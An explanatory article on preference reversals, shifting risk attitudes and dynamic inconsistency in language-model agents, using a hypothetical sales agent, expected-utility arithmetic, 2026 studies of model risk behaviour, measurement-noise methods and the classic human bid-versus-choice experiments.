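# Preference reversals, shifting risk attitudes and dynamic inconsistency in AI decision-making

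## Three ways an agent's choices can fail to fit together

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A language model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send e-mails, place orders or move money. Firms now let these agents settle trade-offs under uncertainty, such as how much return to give up for safety. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and aims, offers ways to check whether a set of choices could come from one stable set of priorities. An agent can fail these checks even when each choice looks sensible by itself.

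A small software firm has an agent handle its sales for a week. On Monday two leads come in. Lead A has a 90% chance of becoming a $400 contract, and lead B has a 15% chance of becoming a $2,400 contract. The firm has time to pursue only one. The owner asks which, and the agent picks A. In the afternoon another company offers to buy leads, so the owner asks for the lowest price the firm should accept for each. The agent answers $350 for A and $450 for B.

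The agent also picks one advertising campaign a day. It starts every morning with $1,000 and returns whatever it holds to the firm every night. A steady campaign always adds $400. A risky one has a 50% chance of adding $1,000 and otherwise adds nothing. On Monday the agent picks the steady campaign. On Tuesday a customer cancels a signed order, and the agent ends the day down $600. On Wednesday the agent again starts with $1,000 and has the same two campaigns at the same odds, but it picks the risky one.

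On Monday the agent also planned how to handle lead A. It would give a demonstration on Thursday and drop the lead if the customer asked for a feature the product lacked. On Thursday the customer asks for such a feature, but the agent spends another $150 on the lead.

### What each failure compares

The answers about the leads form a preference reversal, in which two ways of asking about the same options imply opposite rankings, beyond what random error explains. If $450 is the lowest price the firm would accept for B, then B is worth $450 to the firm, and by the same reasoning A is worth $350. More money is better than less, so B ranks above A, yet the direct choice put A above B. Lead A is a P-bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and lead B is a D-bet, with a low chance of a large one. People often choose the P-bet but price the D-bet higher, and four recent commercial models have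 done the same. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the human pattern mainly to violations of this principle, especially people overpricing D-bets.

The campaigns involve only one way of asking, but at different moments. An agent's risk attitude is how it trades expected gain against risk, given its beliefs about the odds. That attitude is nonstationary if it changes over a sequence of choices in a way that wealth, odds, horizon and information do not explain. The best-known example is loss chasing, which is taking more risk after a loss in order to win the loss back. Researchers have looked for it in models that play betting games. An agent that became timid after a win would also have a nonstationary risk attitude.

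Thursday's extra $150 is a case of dynamic inconsistency, a mismatch between a plan and a later act. An agent is dynamically consistent if it later chooses what its plan prescribed for that point. The plan for lead A covered the event that occurred, so the agent cannot justify departing from it by citing a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the human example of someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence. It also calls this switch a "preference reversal", which invites confusion. The saver is dynamically inconsistent because the act departs from an earlier intention, whereas the reversal about the leads could happen within a minute.

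An agent can show one of these failures without the others. If the agent had planned on Monday to take the risky campaign after any bad day, and then did so, it would be dynamically consistent, but its risk attitude would still be nonstationary. Another agent might choose A over B but price B higher every day for a year, which would be a preference reversal without any drift.

### Lotteries, expected utility and the certainty equivalent

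Decision theorists call any list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. Both leads and the risky campaign are lotteries. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For lead A that is 0.9 × $400 = $360, and for lead B it is 0.15 × $2,400 = $360, so expected value gives no reason to favour either. The risky campaign has an expected value of $500, which is $100 more than the steady one pays.

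Turning down that extra $100 is not a mistake. Expected utility theory allows for it by replacing each amount of money with a number for how much the amount is worth to the agent, its utility, and averaging those numbers instead. Suppose that the utility of holding w dollars is −1/w, which rises as w rises, but ever more slowly. The risky campaign leaves the agent with either $2,000 or $1,000. Its expected utility is

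½ × (−1/2,000) + ½ × (−1/1,000) = −0.00075.

A certain holding of about $1,333 has the same utility as the gamble, since −1/1,333 is also about −0.00075. The agent began with $1,000, so it values the gamble exactly as much as a sure gain of about $333. This sure amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. The steady campaign pays $400, which is more, so an agent with this utility function should take it.

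An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount it values equally. The agent is risk-averse if that amount is below the gamble's expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if it is above. Researchers can measure a language model's certainty equivalent by varying the sure amount until the model's choice flips. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units in an imaginary game) against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each of the eleven questions 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, which is clearly risk-averse, and the later GPT-5.6 had one of 9.49. The paper classifies GPT-5.6 as risk-neutral because the sure amounts moved in whole tokens, so a model that gambles against 9 and takes the sure thing at 10, the gamble's expected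 value, gets a fitted value of about 9.5.

The function −1/w belongs to a family with the name constant relative risk aversion:

u(w) = w^(1−r)/(1−r).

The formula raises wealth, w, to the power of 1 − r and divides the result by 1 − r, so r = 2 gives −1/w. At r = 1 it would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of w is used instead. The parameter r measures how risk-averse the agent is, and negative values describe risk-seeking. For an agent that starts with $1,000, the risky campaign has a certainty equivalent of $500 at r = 0, $414 at r = 1, $333 at r = 2 and $265 at r = 3. "Constant relative" means that if both the agent's wealth and the prizes grow tenfold, the certainty equivalent grows tenfold too.

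With this family, the steady campaign is the better choice for any r above about 1.2, and the risky campaign is better for any r below that. Monday's choice requires an r on one side of 1.2 and Wednesday's requires an r on the other, so no single r fits both days. Any r would have been acceptable if it had fit both choices. Two choices are very weak evidence of a shift in attitude, because a model that samples its answers at random may choose differently without one.

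An estimate of r also combines a person's attitude to risk with how much she values money, and we can't separate the two from her choice alone. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, she may take a small certain sum over a slim chance of a fortune because she dislikes risk or because she has no use for a fortune.

### "Preference" as a pattern in choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains preferring one option to another, roughly, as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. That is a comparative attitude, and whether a language model has attitudes is disputed. The arithmetic above does not depend on the answer, because "the agent prefers A to B" can mean simply that the agent reliably picks A over B when it can have either. This reading, which economists call revealed preference, implies nothing about experience or inner wanting. *The Innate Economic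 Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this reading. It makes a model answer with a single label, A or B, and treats the label as the choice.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, describe a coherent preference as an ordering of the alternatives that stays the same across framings and methods of elicitation. If the ordering varies, an observer can report what the agent chooses and what prices it sets, but has no single ranking to report. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, raised the same difficulty about people, asking in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different orderings. For the sales agent, the practical answer is to state the procedure along with the result. The agent ranks A first when choosing and B first when pricing.

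A model that reasons well can still make choices that reveal no stable ranking of competing ends. Buchanan and Foster note that a capable model finds the known answer to a factual question, but that a choice between such ends has no correct answer in the abstract.

### When a changed choice is legitimate

Many changes of choice are what a consistent agent should produce, and a test that ignores them will find failures everywhere.

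New information is the most obvious legitimate reason for an agent's choices to change. If the risky campaign had failed on Monday and Tuesday, the agent might reasonably have lowered its estimate of the odds and become more cautious. But Tuesday's cancelled order gave the agent no information about the campaigns. When an agent's beliefs might have changed, it helps to ask for them separately from its choices. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, which tested six models in drone navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Each model first reported how risky the situation looked and then picked an action from a graded scale. The researchers treated risk attitude as the way a model's action depended on its report. If a model acts more boldly because it sees less danger, its belief has changed, but its risk attitude may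 be the same. New information can also justify dropping a plan, provided the plan had not already allowed for it.

A change in wealth can also change the agent's choice. If r stays at 2 but the agent starts the morning with $9,000 instead of $1,000, the certainty equivalent of the risky campaign rises from $333 to $474. The agent should now refuse the sure $400 and gamble, even though its risk attitude is the same. A change in wealth cannot explain Wednesday's choice, even if the $600 loss had carried over. With only $400 in hand, the certainty equivalent would be $222, and the agent should have preferred the steady campaign more strongly than before.

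Changes in risk aversion as the stakes grow also need careful interpretation. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, gave up for certainty rose from roughly 5% to roughly 15%. An agent with a constant r and fixed background wealth would also show a rise, because a $10 gamble is tiny relative to that wealth and a $10 million gamble may be much larger than it. An agent may also reasonably value a gamble differently depending on who bears the outcome. The same model valued the 20-token gamble at 9.10 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.98 when playing for a person.

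A shorter horizon can turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose the firm must have $5,000 by Friday night to pay its rent, its account holds $4,200 on Thursday morning, and the day's gains now stay in the account. Two days of the steady campaign would bring in the $800 it needs, so the agent should choose that campaign on Thursday. That evening, an unexpected $400 refund to a customer takes the account back to $4,200, with only one day left. The steady campaign would now bring the balance to only $4,600, while the risky one gives an even chance of making the rent, so the agent should choose the risky one on Friday. To an observer who does not know about the rent, the agent would seem to be growing more reckless.

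Indifference is harder to rule out. An agent that values two options equally may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments in a fairly stable order, but the strength of their preferences shifted when an option moved to another place in the menu or when a plainly worse third option was added. These shifts changed the models' choices only when they were close to indifferent. Indifference would explain why an agent picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, but not why it prices them $100 apart, since an agent that values two leads equally should price them about equally.

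If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one should settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who ranks neither a six-day beach holiday nor a two-month painting course above the other, but is not indifferent, because a seventh day at the beach would not settle her choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurable options can make a plan fail even if the agent's preferences never change. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham sets out to sacrifice his son and turns back at the foot of the mountain. Each decision is defensible when he makes it, but together they leave him worse off than if he had stayed at home, because his son no longer trusts him.

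### Why the mismatches matter

The most immediate problem is that advice can depend on the form of the question. The owner of the software firm would keep lead A after asking for a pick and lead B after asking for prices, and might never learn that the other question had a different answer. Milder versions appear in consumer choices. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book travel for customers, varied the prompt format for six models. The format changed how decisively a model chose and the dollar values its choices implied, but not the direction of its preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* (2026) found that a model's implied willingness to pay varied widely when the question was merely paraphrased. A firm that used either kind of figure to set a budget would be basing it partly on how it had phrased the question.

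A trading partner can deliberately exploit a mismatch. If the agent would also buy at the prices it quotes, a trader could sell it lead B for $450, give it A, which it prefers, in exchange for B, and then buy A back for $350. The firm would have the same leads as before and $100 less. Buchanan and Foster warn of such a money pump when a model's choices are circular, and the loss falls on whoever delegated the decision. It is less clear how often this could happen in practice, because the trader has to find the inconsistent pair and the agent has to keep trading without noticing.

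Shifting risk attitudes also make a model harder to evaluate before deployment. A laboratory might measure the certainty equivalent in isolated questions and expect the same caution from an agent after several days of losses. Mikaelson and colleagues say that answers to lottery questions may not predict behaviour in longer and more consequential tasks. Sun and colleagues report that most of their models were steady. For a given level of perceived risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common action in 99.7% of trials on average, and Grok 4, the least steady, in 80.3%. However, they reset each model's memory between trials, whereas an agent at work keeps its earlier wins and losses in its context. An agent that is steady across resets could still behave very differently after a loss that remains in its context.

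## Fixing what counts as the agent and measuring its random variation

The software firm's sales agent consists of a language model, the owner's instructions, tools for sending e-mail and buying advertising, a record of the week so far, and settings that control how the model answers. Changing any of these can change the agent's choice, so a test has to specify the agent configuration, which is the model version, system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any conversation), tools, context and settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the reasoning setting, which controls how much working the model writes before it answers.

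*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's state at any moment as its goal, the conversation so far, its memory and retrieved documents, its available tools, and its environment. If a customer disputes a refund, a support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a human in a third. The model's random draws can cause these differences, but so can a change to the database between runs. Variation across runs measures the agent's own randomness only if the researcher holds the state fixed.

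The harness, the program that surrounds the model, also matters. It sets the system prompt and tools and passes results back to the model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats two harnesses as two different wordings of the question. On that view, a certainty equivalent measured in a bare chat window is not yet evidence about the same model inside a purchasing system.

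### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a higher one evens out the probabilities. Suppose a model must answer A or B and gives A a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 that probability rises to about 0.84, and at temperature zero the model always answers A because it always takes the most likely token. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for studies that use models to label data, includes a demonstration with 100 draws in which the share of A answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. At those rates, a single call returns the less common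 answer 8% to 32% of the time.

Messing points out that setting the temperature to zero only hides a model's uncertainty. A model that gives answer A a probability of 0.51 will then choose A every time, and so will one that gives it 0.99. Researchers studying preferences need to tell these two models apart. If the agent will be deployed at temperature zero, they should test it that way, but repeating the identical question will then add little information.

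Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the last digit can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that operators have begun to adopt routines whose results do not depend on the batch.

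Estimates of the size of this effect differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent OpenAI's models thousands of requests with the random number generator fixed, and found that the outputs diverged rarely and at only a few token positions. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy at temperature zero varied with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. Both can be true if one early change alters the rest of a long chain of reasoning. A one-token answer has fewer chances to change, and should do so mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

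A provider can also replace the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such silent updates among the causes of unstable output but does not quantify them. *Verifying LLM Inference* notes that even with publicly released weights, the same model has performed differently at different providers. A researcher can record the date, the provider and the full version identifier, and repeat a few fixed questions at the start and end of the study. Interleaving the conditions also helps. If all the "before a loss" questions run on Monday and all the "after a loss" questions on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like an effect of losing.

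How much wording matters depends on the task, so a researcher can't apply a noise figure from one task to another. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues asked models to choose between two names, numbers or fictional cities. In each of these three domains, they gave every model 200 pairs in both orders and 50 paraphrases, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model and domain. They attributed between 1% and 20% of the variance in win rates to the paraphrase. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and 4% of the variance in fluency, while repeated sampling from one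 model accounted for 11% and 34% respectively.

Some paraphrases also change the question. One of Blumer and colleagues' prompts asked which of two numbers the model "would put first". In an earlier version of their data, only 0.2% of comparisons with this prompt were inconsistent with a single ranking, probably because the model read it as a request to sort. When the prompt asked which number the model fancied, a third were inconsistent. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. For gambles, "Which would you choose?" and "Which is the better bet?" may not meet that requirement, since the second can be read as a question about expected value.

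The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than their content does. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first in 82% of Blumer and colleagues' comparisons, against 51% to 57% for the other four models. GPT-5 Mini had almost no such tendency with names, but it picked the first of two cities only 39% of the time. A correction that works in one domain may therefore fail in another, so it is safer to present every pair in both orders. Reasoning models may need this less, since Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found them less sensitive than conversational models to order and framing in risky choices.

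If the first option is always labelled "A", a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Swapping the options balances both effects, but to measure them separately the researcher must also swap the letters, which makes four arrangements of each pair.

Some calls produce no usable choice, because the model refuses or the program can't read its answer. Suppose that in 100 calls the sales agent picks the steady campaign 60 times, picks the risky one 20 times and declines to advise 20 times. The steady campaign then has 75% of the valid answers, but its share could have been anywhere from 60% to 80% had the agent always answered. Reporting that range is better than silently dropping the refusals. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records sampling variation as undefined when a question gets fewer than two valid answers, so a model that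 always refuses is not counted as perfectly stable. Asking again until the format is right also biases the results, towards whichever option the model tends to format correctly.

### Splitting the variance

A baseline measurement repeats the same question in every combination of several wordings and both option orders. Suppose the firm asks the agent to choose between the steady and the risky campaign in five wordings and two orders, with ten calls for each combination. The table gives invented counts of how often the agent picks the risky campaign.

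| Wording | Risky campaign first (10 calls) | Risky campaign second (10 calls) | Share choosing risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.30 |

Overall, the agent picks the risky campaign in 50 of 100 calls. If the researcher had always put that campaign first, the agent would have picked it 70% of the time and seemed risk-seeking.

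If a risky choice counts as 1 and a steady one as 0, the variance of the 100 answers is 0.25. The shares for the two orders are 0.70 and 0.30, each 0.20 away from the average, so order contributes 0.20² = 0.04. The five wordings lie 0.10, 0, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20 from the average, so wording contributes the mean of the squares, 0.02. The remaining 0.19 is sampling noise, the variation among calls with the same wording and order. Order accounts for 16% of the variance, wording for 8% and sampling for 76%. The parts add up exactly because order has the same effect in every wording. Real data would usually need another term for the interaction between order and wording.

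These figures still overstate the effect of wording. Each wording's share comes from only 20 calls, so sampling alone would give the five shares a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with the 0.16 observed. Messing handles this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much variation comes from each source after allowing for noise from the others.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* uses a simpler method, measuring sampling variation with 10 random seeds and one wording, and wording variation with 30 wordings at temperature zero. This separates the two, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording on a two-way choice. A paraphrase that lowers the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49 will reverse the answer at temperature zero, though it would hardly change how often the model chooses A at temperature 1.

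### How many calls a test needs

If an agent picks an option with probability p, the share of n independent calls in which it picks that option has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near one half, ten calls give a standard error of about 0.16, so an observed share of 0.65 is compatible with indifference. A hundred calls reduce the standard error to 0.05.

A researcher who wants to tell a true share of 0.65 from 0.50 needs about 85 calls. That figure assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists:

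n = [(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.15]² ≈ 85.

Here 0.50 and 0.477 are the standard deviations of a single answer when the share is 0.50 and 0.65, respectively, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Comparing two measured shares takes more calls because both contain error. If the agent gambles 50% of the time before a loss and 65% after it, detecting the change with the same power takes about 170 calls in each condition.

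We cannot tell from calls with one wording how the agent would respond to another. The variance of the estimated share is roughly the wording variance divided by the number of wordings, plus the sampling variance divided by the total number of calls. Suppose wording shifts the share with a standard deviation of 0.10. A hundred calls with one wording then have a true standard error of about 0.11, more than twice the nominal 0.05. Raising the number of calls to 1,000 only lowers it to 0.10, whereas spreading the original hundred over ten wordings lowers it to 0.06. Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, which rated the safety of answers and the ideology of texts. The missing variation came largely from which model acted as judge. A test that records a direct choice of A or B has no judge, so it may understate the standard error by less.

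### The logit choice rule

Choice shares describe how often an agent picks each option, but a theory of noise should also explain why some choices are more variable than others. The standard account is the logit rule. If an agent values option A at V_A and option B at V_B, its probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(V_A − V_B))).

The sensitivity parameter α measures how closely the agent's choices follow the options' values. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when α is large it picks the more valuable option almost every time. For any positive α, its choices vary most when the options are close in value. The rule is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the agent picks the option with the higher sum.

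With the utility function −1/w, the risky campaign was worth a sure $333 and the steady one pays $400, so their values differ by 0.67 if V is in hundreds of dollars. The agent picks the steady campaign 66% of the time at α = 1 and 97% of the time at α = 5. An agent with α = 1 would choose steady on Monday and risky on Wednesday about 22% of the time (0.66 × 0.34), even if Tuesday's loss had no effect on it.

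More noise can also look like a change in risk attitude. If α fell from 1 to 0.2 after a loss, the share of steady choices would drop from 66% to 53%, and the agent would appear bolder even though it valued both campaigns as before. The researcher can check for this by including pairs in which the agent normally prefers the gamble. Extra noise would make it gamble less often on those pairs, while a real increase in risk tolerance would make it gamble more often on both kinds of pair.

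*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) presents a way to estimate α when an agent's beliefs and utilities are unknown. Subjective expected utility is expected utility computed with the agent's own probabilities. The data depend only on α times the difference in value, so doubling every value and halving α changes nothing. Helzner therefore sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and compares values of α only within one experimental design. He also cites the economists Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), who warn that with α fixed, such models can rank agents wrongly by risk aversion. A very high r can shrink the differences in utility until the predicted choice is close to 50/50, which makes the more cautious agent seem more likely to gamble. Measuring V by certainty equivalents, as in the campaign example, avoids this problem when the choice is between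 a gamble and a sure amount.

Helzner tried the method on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose among insurance claims to investigate and among bets on urns whose contents were partly unknown. Helzner used five temperature settings, with about 300 choices at each, and balanced the position of the options. GPT-4o's choices became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the urns, its estimated α fell from 110 at temperature zero to 52 at temperature 1.5, and on the insurance claims it fell by about 25 per unit of temperature. Sampling temperature is therefore a different quantity from α, although it can affect α.

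The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inconclusive. Its estimated slope on the insurance claims was −2.9, with a 90% interval from −42.9 to 30.8. The design could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner's α also describes more than the choice itself, because one model call wrote an assessment of each option and a second call chose among the assessments. The method recovered α well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities, which is a good reason to ask an agent for its probabilities directly.

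The logit rule assumes the values stay fixed from call to call. Some agents may instead switch between rankings, and separating those switches from mistakes requires a true-and-error model.

### Fresh calls, one conversation, or forked contexts

The formulas for sample size assume independent answers, and whether answers are independent depends on how the researcher repeats the question. A fresh call doesn't include earlier questions or answers, so no answer can influence the next. This makes fresh calls the right way to estimate a choice share or α, but it also means they can't show whether the agent changes with experience.

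In one continuing conversation, the agent sees its earlier answers. This is closer to how the sales agent works, and it lets any effect of wins and losses build up. But a hundred answers from one conversation are not a hundred independent observations. If the agent picks the steady campaign every time, it may have a firm preference, or it may be copying its first answer. A change halfway through is also ambiguous, because the agent may be responding to poorer results or to a longer conversation.

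*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a separate prompt for every decision in a set of gambling tasks from psychology. Each prompt listed the model's previous choices and their outcomes, then asked for the next choice. Because the history is text in a prompt, a researcher can copy, edit and reuse it.

To fork a context, the researcher stops a conversation at some point, makes identical copies and asks different copies different questions. With the sales agent, the researcher could make 200 copies on Tuesday night, then ask 100 to choose a campaign and the other 100 for their lowest price for a lead. All the answers would follow the same loss, and none could affect another. Comparing them with answers from copies in which the customer does not cancel the order would show what the loss changed.

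Running a thousand forks from the same bad week measures the agent's response to that week very precisely, but a claim about losses in general needs many different histories. Each fork also ends after a single answer, so forks alone do not show where the agent's own choices would have led it. If the agent uses tools, an order placed in one fork could change what the agent sees in another. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying recorded tool results and freezing the memory, documents and tool list along with the conversation.

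### How steady six models were across fresh calls

Sun and colleagues, whose study separated how a model judges danger from how it responds to it, provide the most detailed figures on consistency across several tasks. In the drone task, the model steered through a grid with hidden wind. In the triage task, it assigned a simulated patient one of five urgency levels, and in the investment task, it divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. To test consistency, the researchers repeated low-, moderate- and high-risk conditions 30 times each, resetting the model's memory between trials.

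In each trial the model rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its action into one of five levels of boldness. The table's first column of figures gives the standard deviation of the ratings under identical conditions, as a percentage of their mean, averaged over the tasks. The next three columns give the share of trials in which the model took its most common action at a similar risk rating. The last column ranks the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

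| Model | Spread of ratings | Drone | Triage | Investment | Rank in drone, triage, investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 1, 2, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 94% | 100% | 70% | 3, 4, 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 100% | 93% | 96% | 4, 5, 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 89% | 91% | 83% | 5, 6, 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 78% | 66% | 97% | 6, 1, 1 |

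Asking for the rating separately helps to show whether the noise is in the model's assessment or its actions. Qwen3 Max's danger ratings in the drone task had a spread of 51.6%, yet its actions all fell into one category. Grok 4's ratings and actions both varied on the drone and triage tasks. The drone ratings warrant some caution because the model gave them only after the flight, when a bad outcome could have influenced them.

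The ranks come from a separate set of 100 trials per task with randomly varied conditions. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its risk ratings to its actions and used the curve's average height as the measure of its risk attitude. They report a Kendall's W of 1.00 (p = 0.017) for the three rankings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. But that figure excludes Grok 4, which was the boldest model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With all six models in the table, W is about 0.62 and p is about 0.10, so the agreement is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

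Chance is still a poor explanation for the agreement among the other five models. Three random orderings of five models would all match only once in 14,400 times, or at most once in 2,400 if we could choose which of the six to drop. The five models' stable order fits the paper's title, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. But a firm that had measured Grok 4 only with the drone would have been badly wrong about its behaviour in triage, and would have had no sign of this from the drone ranking. Ranks are also relative, so all five models could have become bolder from one task to the next without changing places.

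The study names the models but gives no temperature or reasoning setting, so the agent is only partly specified. It uses one prompt template per task, so the repeats do not measure the effect of wording. Because of the memory resets, a model that takes more risk after each lost investment could have produced exactly the same table.

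## Testing whether choices and prices agree

Researchers can test a model for preference reversals using fresh calls, because a reversal doesn't depend on a history of wins and losses. Psychologists developed the basic test on people more than fifty years ago. They asked people which of two gambles they would rather play, asked separately what each gamble was worth, and checked whether people chose the gamble they valued more highly.

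### The human experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired gambles with about the same expected value. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the D-bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. They suspected that people choose mainly by the odds but set prices mainly by the size of the prize. If so, many people would choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the D-bet.

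In their first experiment, 173 students chose one gamble from each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to each gamble. In the second, students named the highest price they would pay for a ticket. The bets in both experiments were imaginary. In the third, 14 students went through the procedure one at a time and played the gambles on a roulette wheel for money. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions in the paper.

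| Experiment | Price requested | Chose P-bet: share pricing D-bet higher | Chose D-bet: share pricing P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real payoffs | Selling | 56% | 11% |

In all three experiments, reversals were much more common in the predicted direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected a model in which each person has one true preference and misreports it at a fixed rate in each task. Testing whether error rates that differ between the two bets could explain the asymmetry requires repeated answers. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. Students in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred their chosen gamble, from 1 to 4. Among those who chose the P-bet, ratings averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

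Selling prices for D-bets averaged $3.56 above expected value in the first experiment, while buying prices in the second averaged 4 cents below it. Selling prices make a cleaner test. When a person pays $3 for a gamble, every possible outcome is $3 lower for her, so expected utility theory permits some reversals with buying prices but none with selling prices, as Lichtenstein and Slovic note.

The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the experimenter walked them through a money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

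Loomes and Pogrebna credit Grether and Plott (1979) with bringing preference reversals to economists' attention. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott tried to explain the effect away, for example as a result of weak incentives. Playing for money did not remove the effect, and may not have strengthened it. Among people who chose the P-bet, 56% reversed when nothing depended on their answers and 70% reversed when they played for money. But the people playing for money chose the P-bet less often, so the predicted reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups.

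When a person's choice disagrees with their prices, one or both prices may be wrong, or their choices may be circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these cases in 1990 by adding a sure amount between the two prices. The software firm could do the same with its sales agent, which chose lead A over lead B but priced A at $350 and B at $450. The owner would ask the agent to choose between A and a sure $400, and between B and a sure $400.

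| A or $400? | B or $400? | Diagnosis | Share of human reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $400 | Takes $400 | Price of B too high | 66% |
| Takes A | Takes $400 | Price of B too high, price of A too low | 18% |
| Takes $400 | Takes B | Circular choices: A over B, B over $400, $400 over A | 10% |
| Takes A | Takes B | Price of A too low | 6% |

Overpriced D-bets were involved in more than four-fifths of the human reversals, and only a tenth came from circular choices. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), which reanalyses data from 198 of the participants, finds the effect in every pair of gambles it covers. If the sales agent only overprices B, the firm can stop asking for prices and rely on the agent's choices, but if those choices are circular, they don't give the firm a ranking either.

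### Building the test for a language model

The first step is to write pairs of gambles. The two gambles in each pair should have similar expected values, so that neither is obviously better. The P-bet should have a slightly higher expected value in some pairs and the D-bet in others, which shows whether expected value affects the agent's answers.

The second human experiment used 49 pairs and shows which features produce reversals. The larger the D-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the D-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no relationship with how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). The more the D-bet's loss exceeded the P-bet's, the more people chose the P-bet (0.82), but this difference did not affect their prices. A researcher can therefore find more reversals by giving the D-bet a much larger prize and a larger loss. The pair with the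 most reversals had both features, and 40 of 66 people reversed on it. A test that uses only such pairs can show that an agent sometimes reverses, but it will exaggerate how often the agent reverses in ordinary work.

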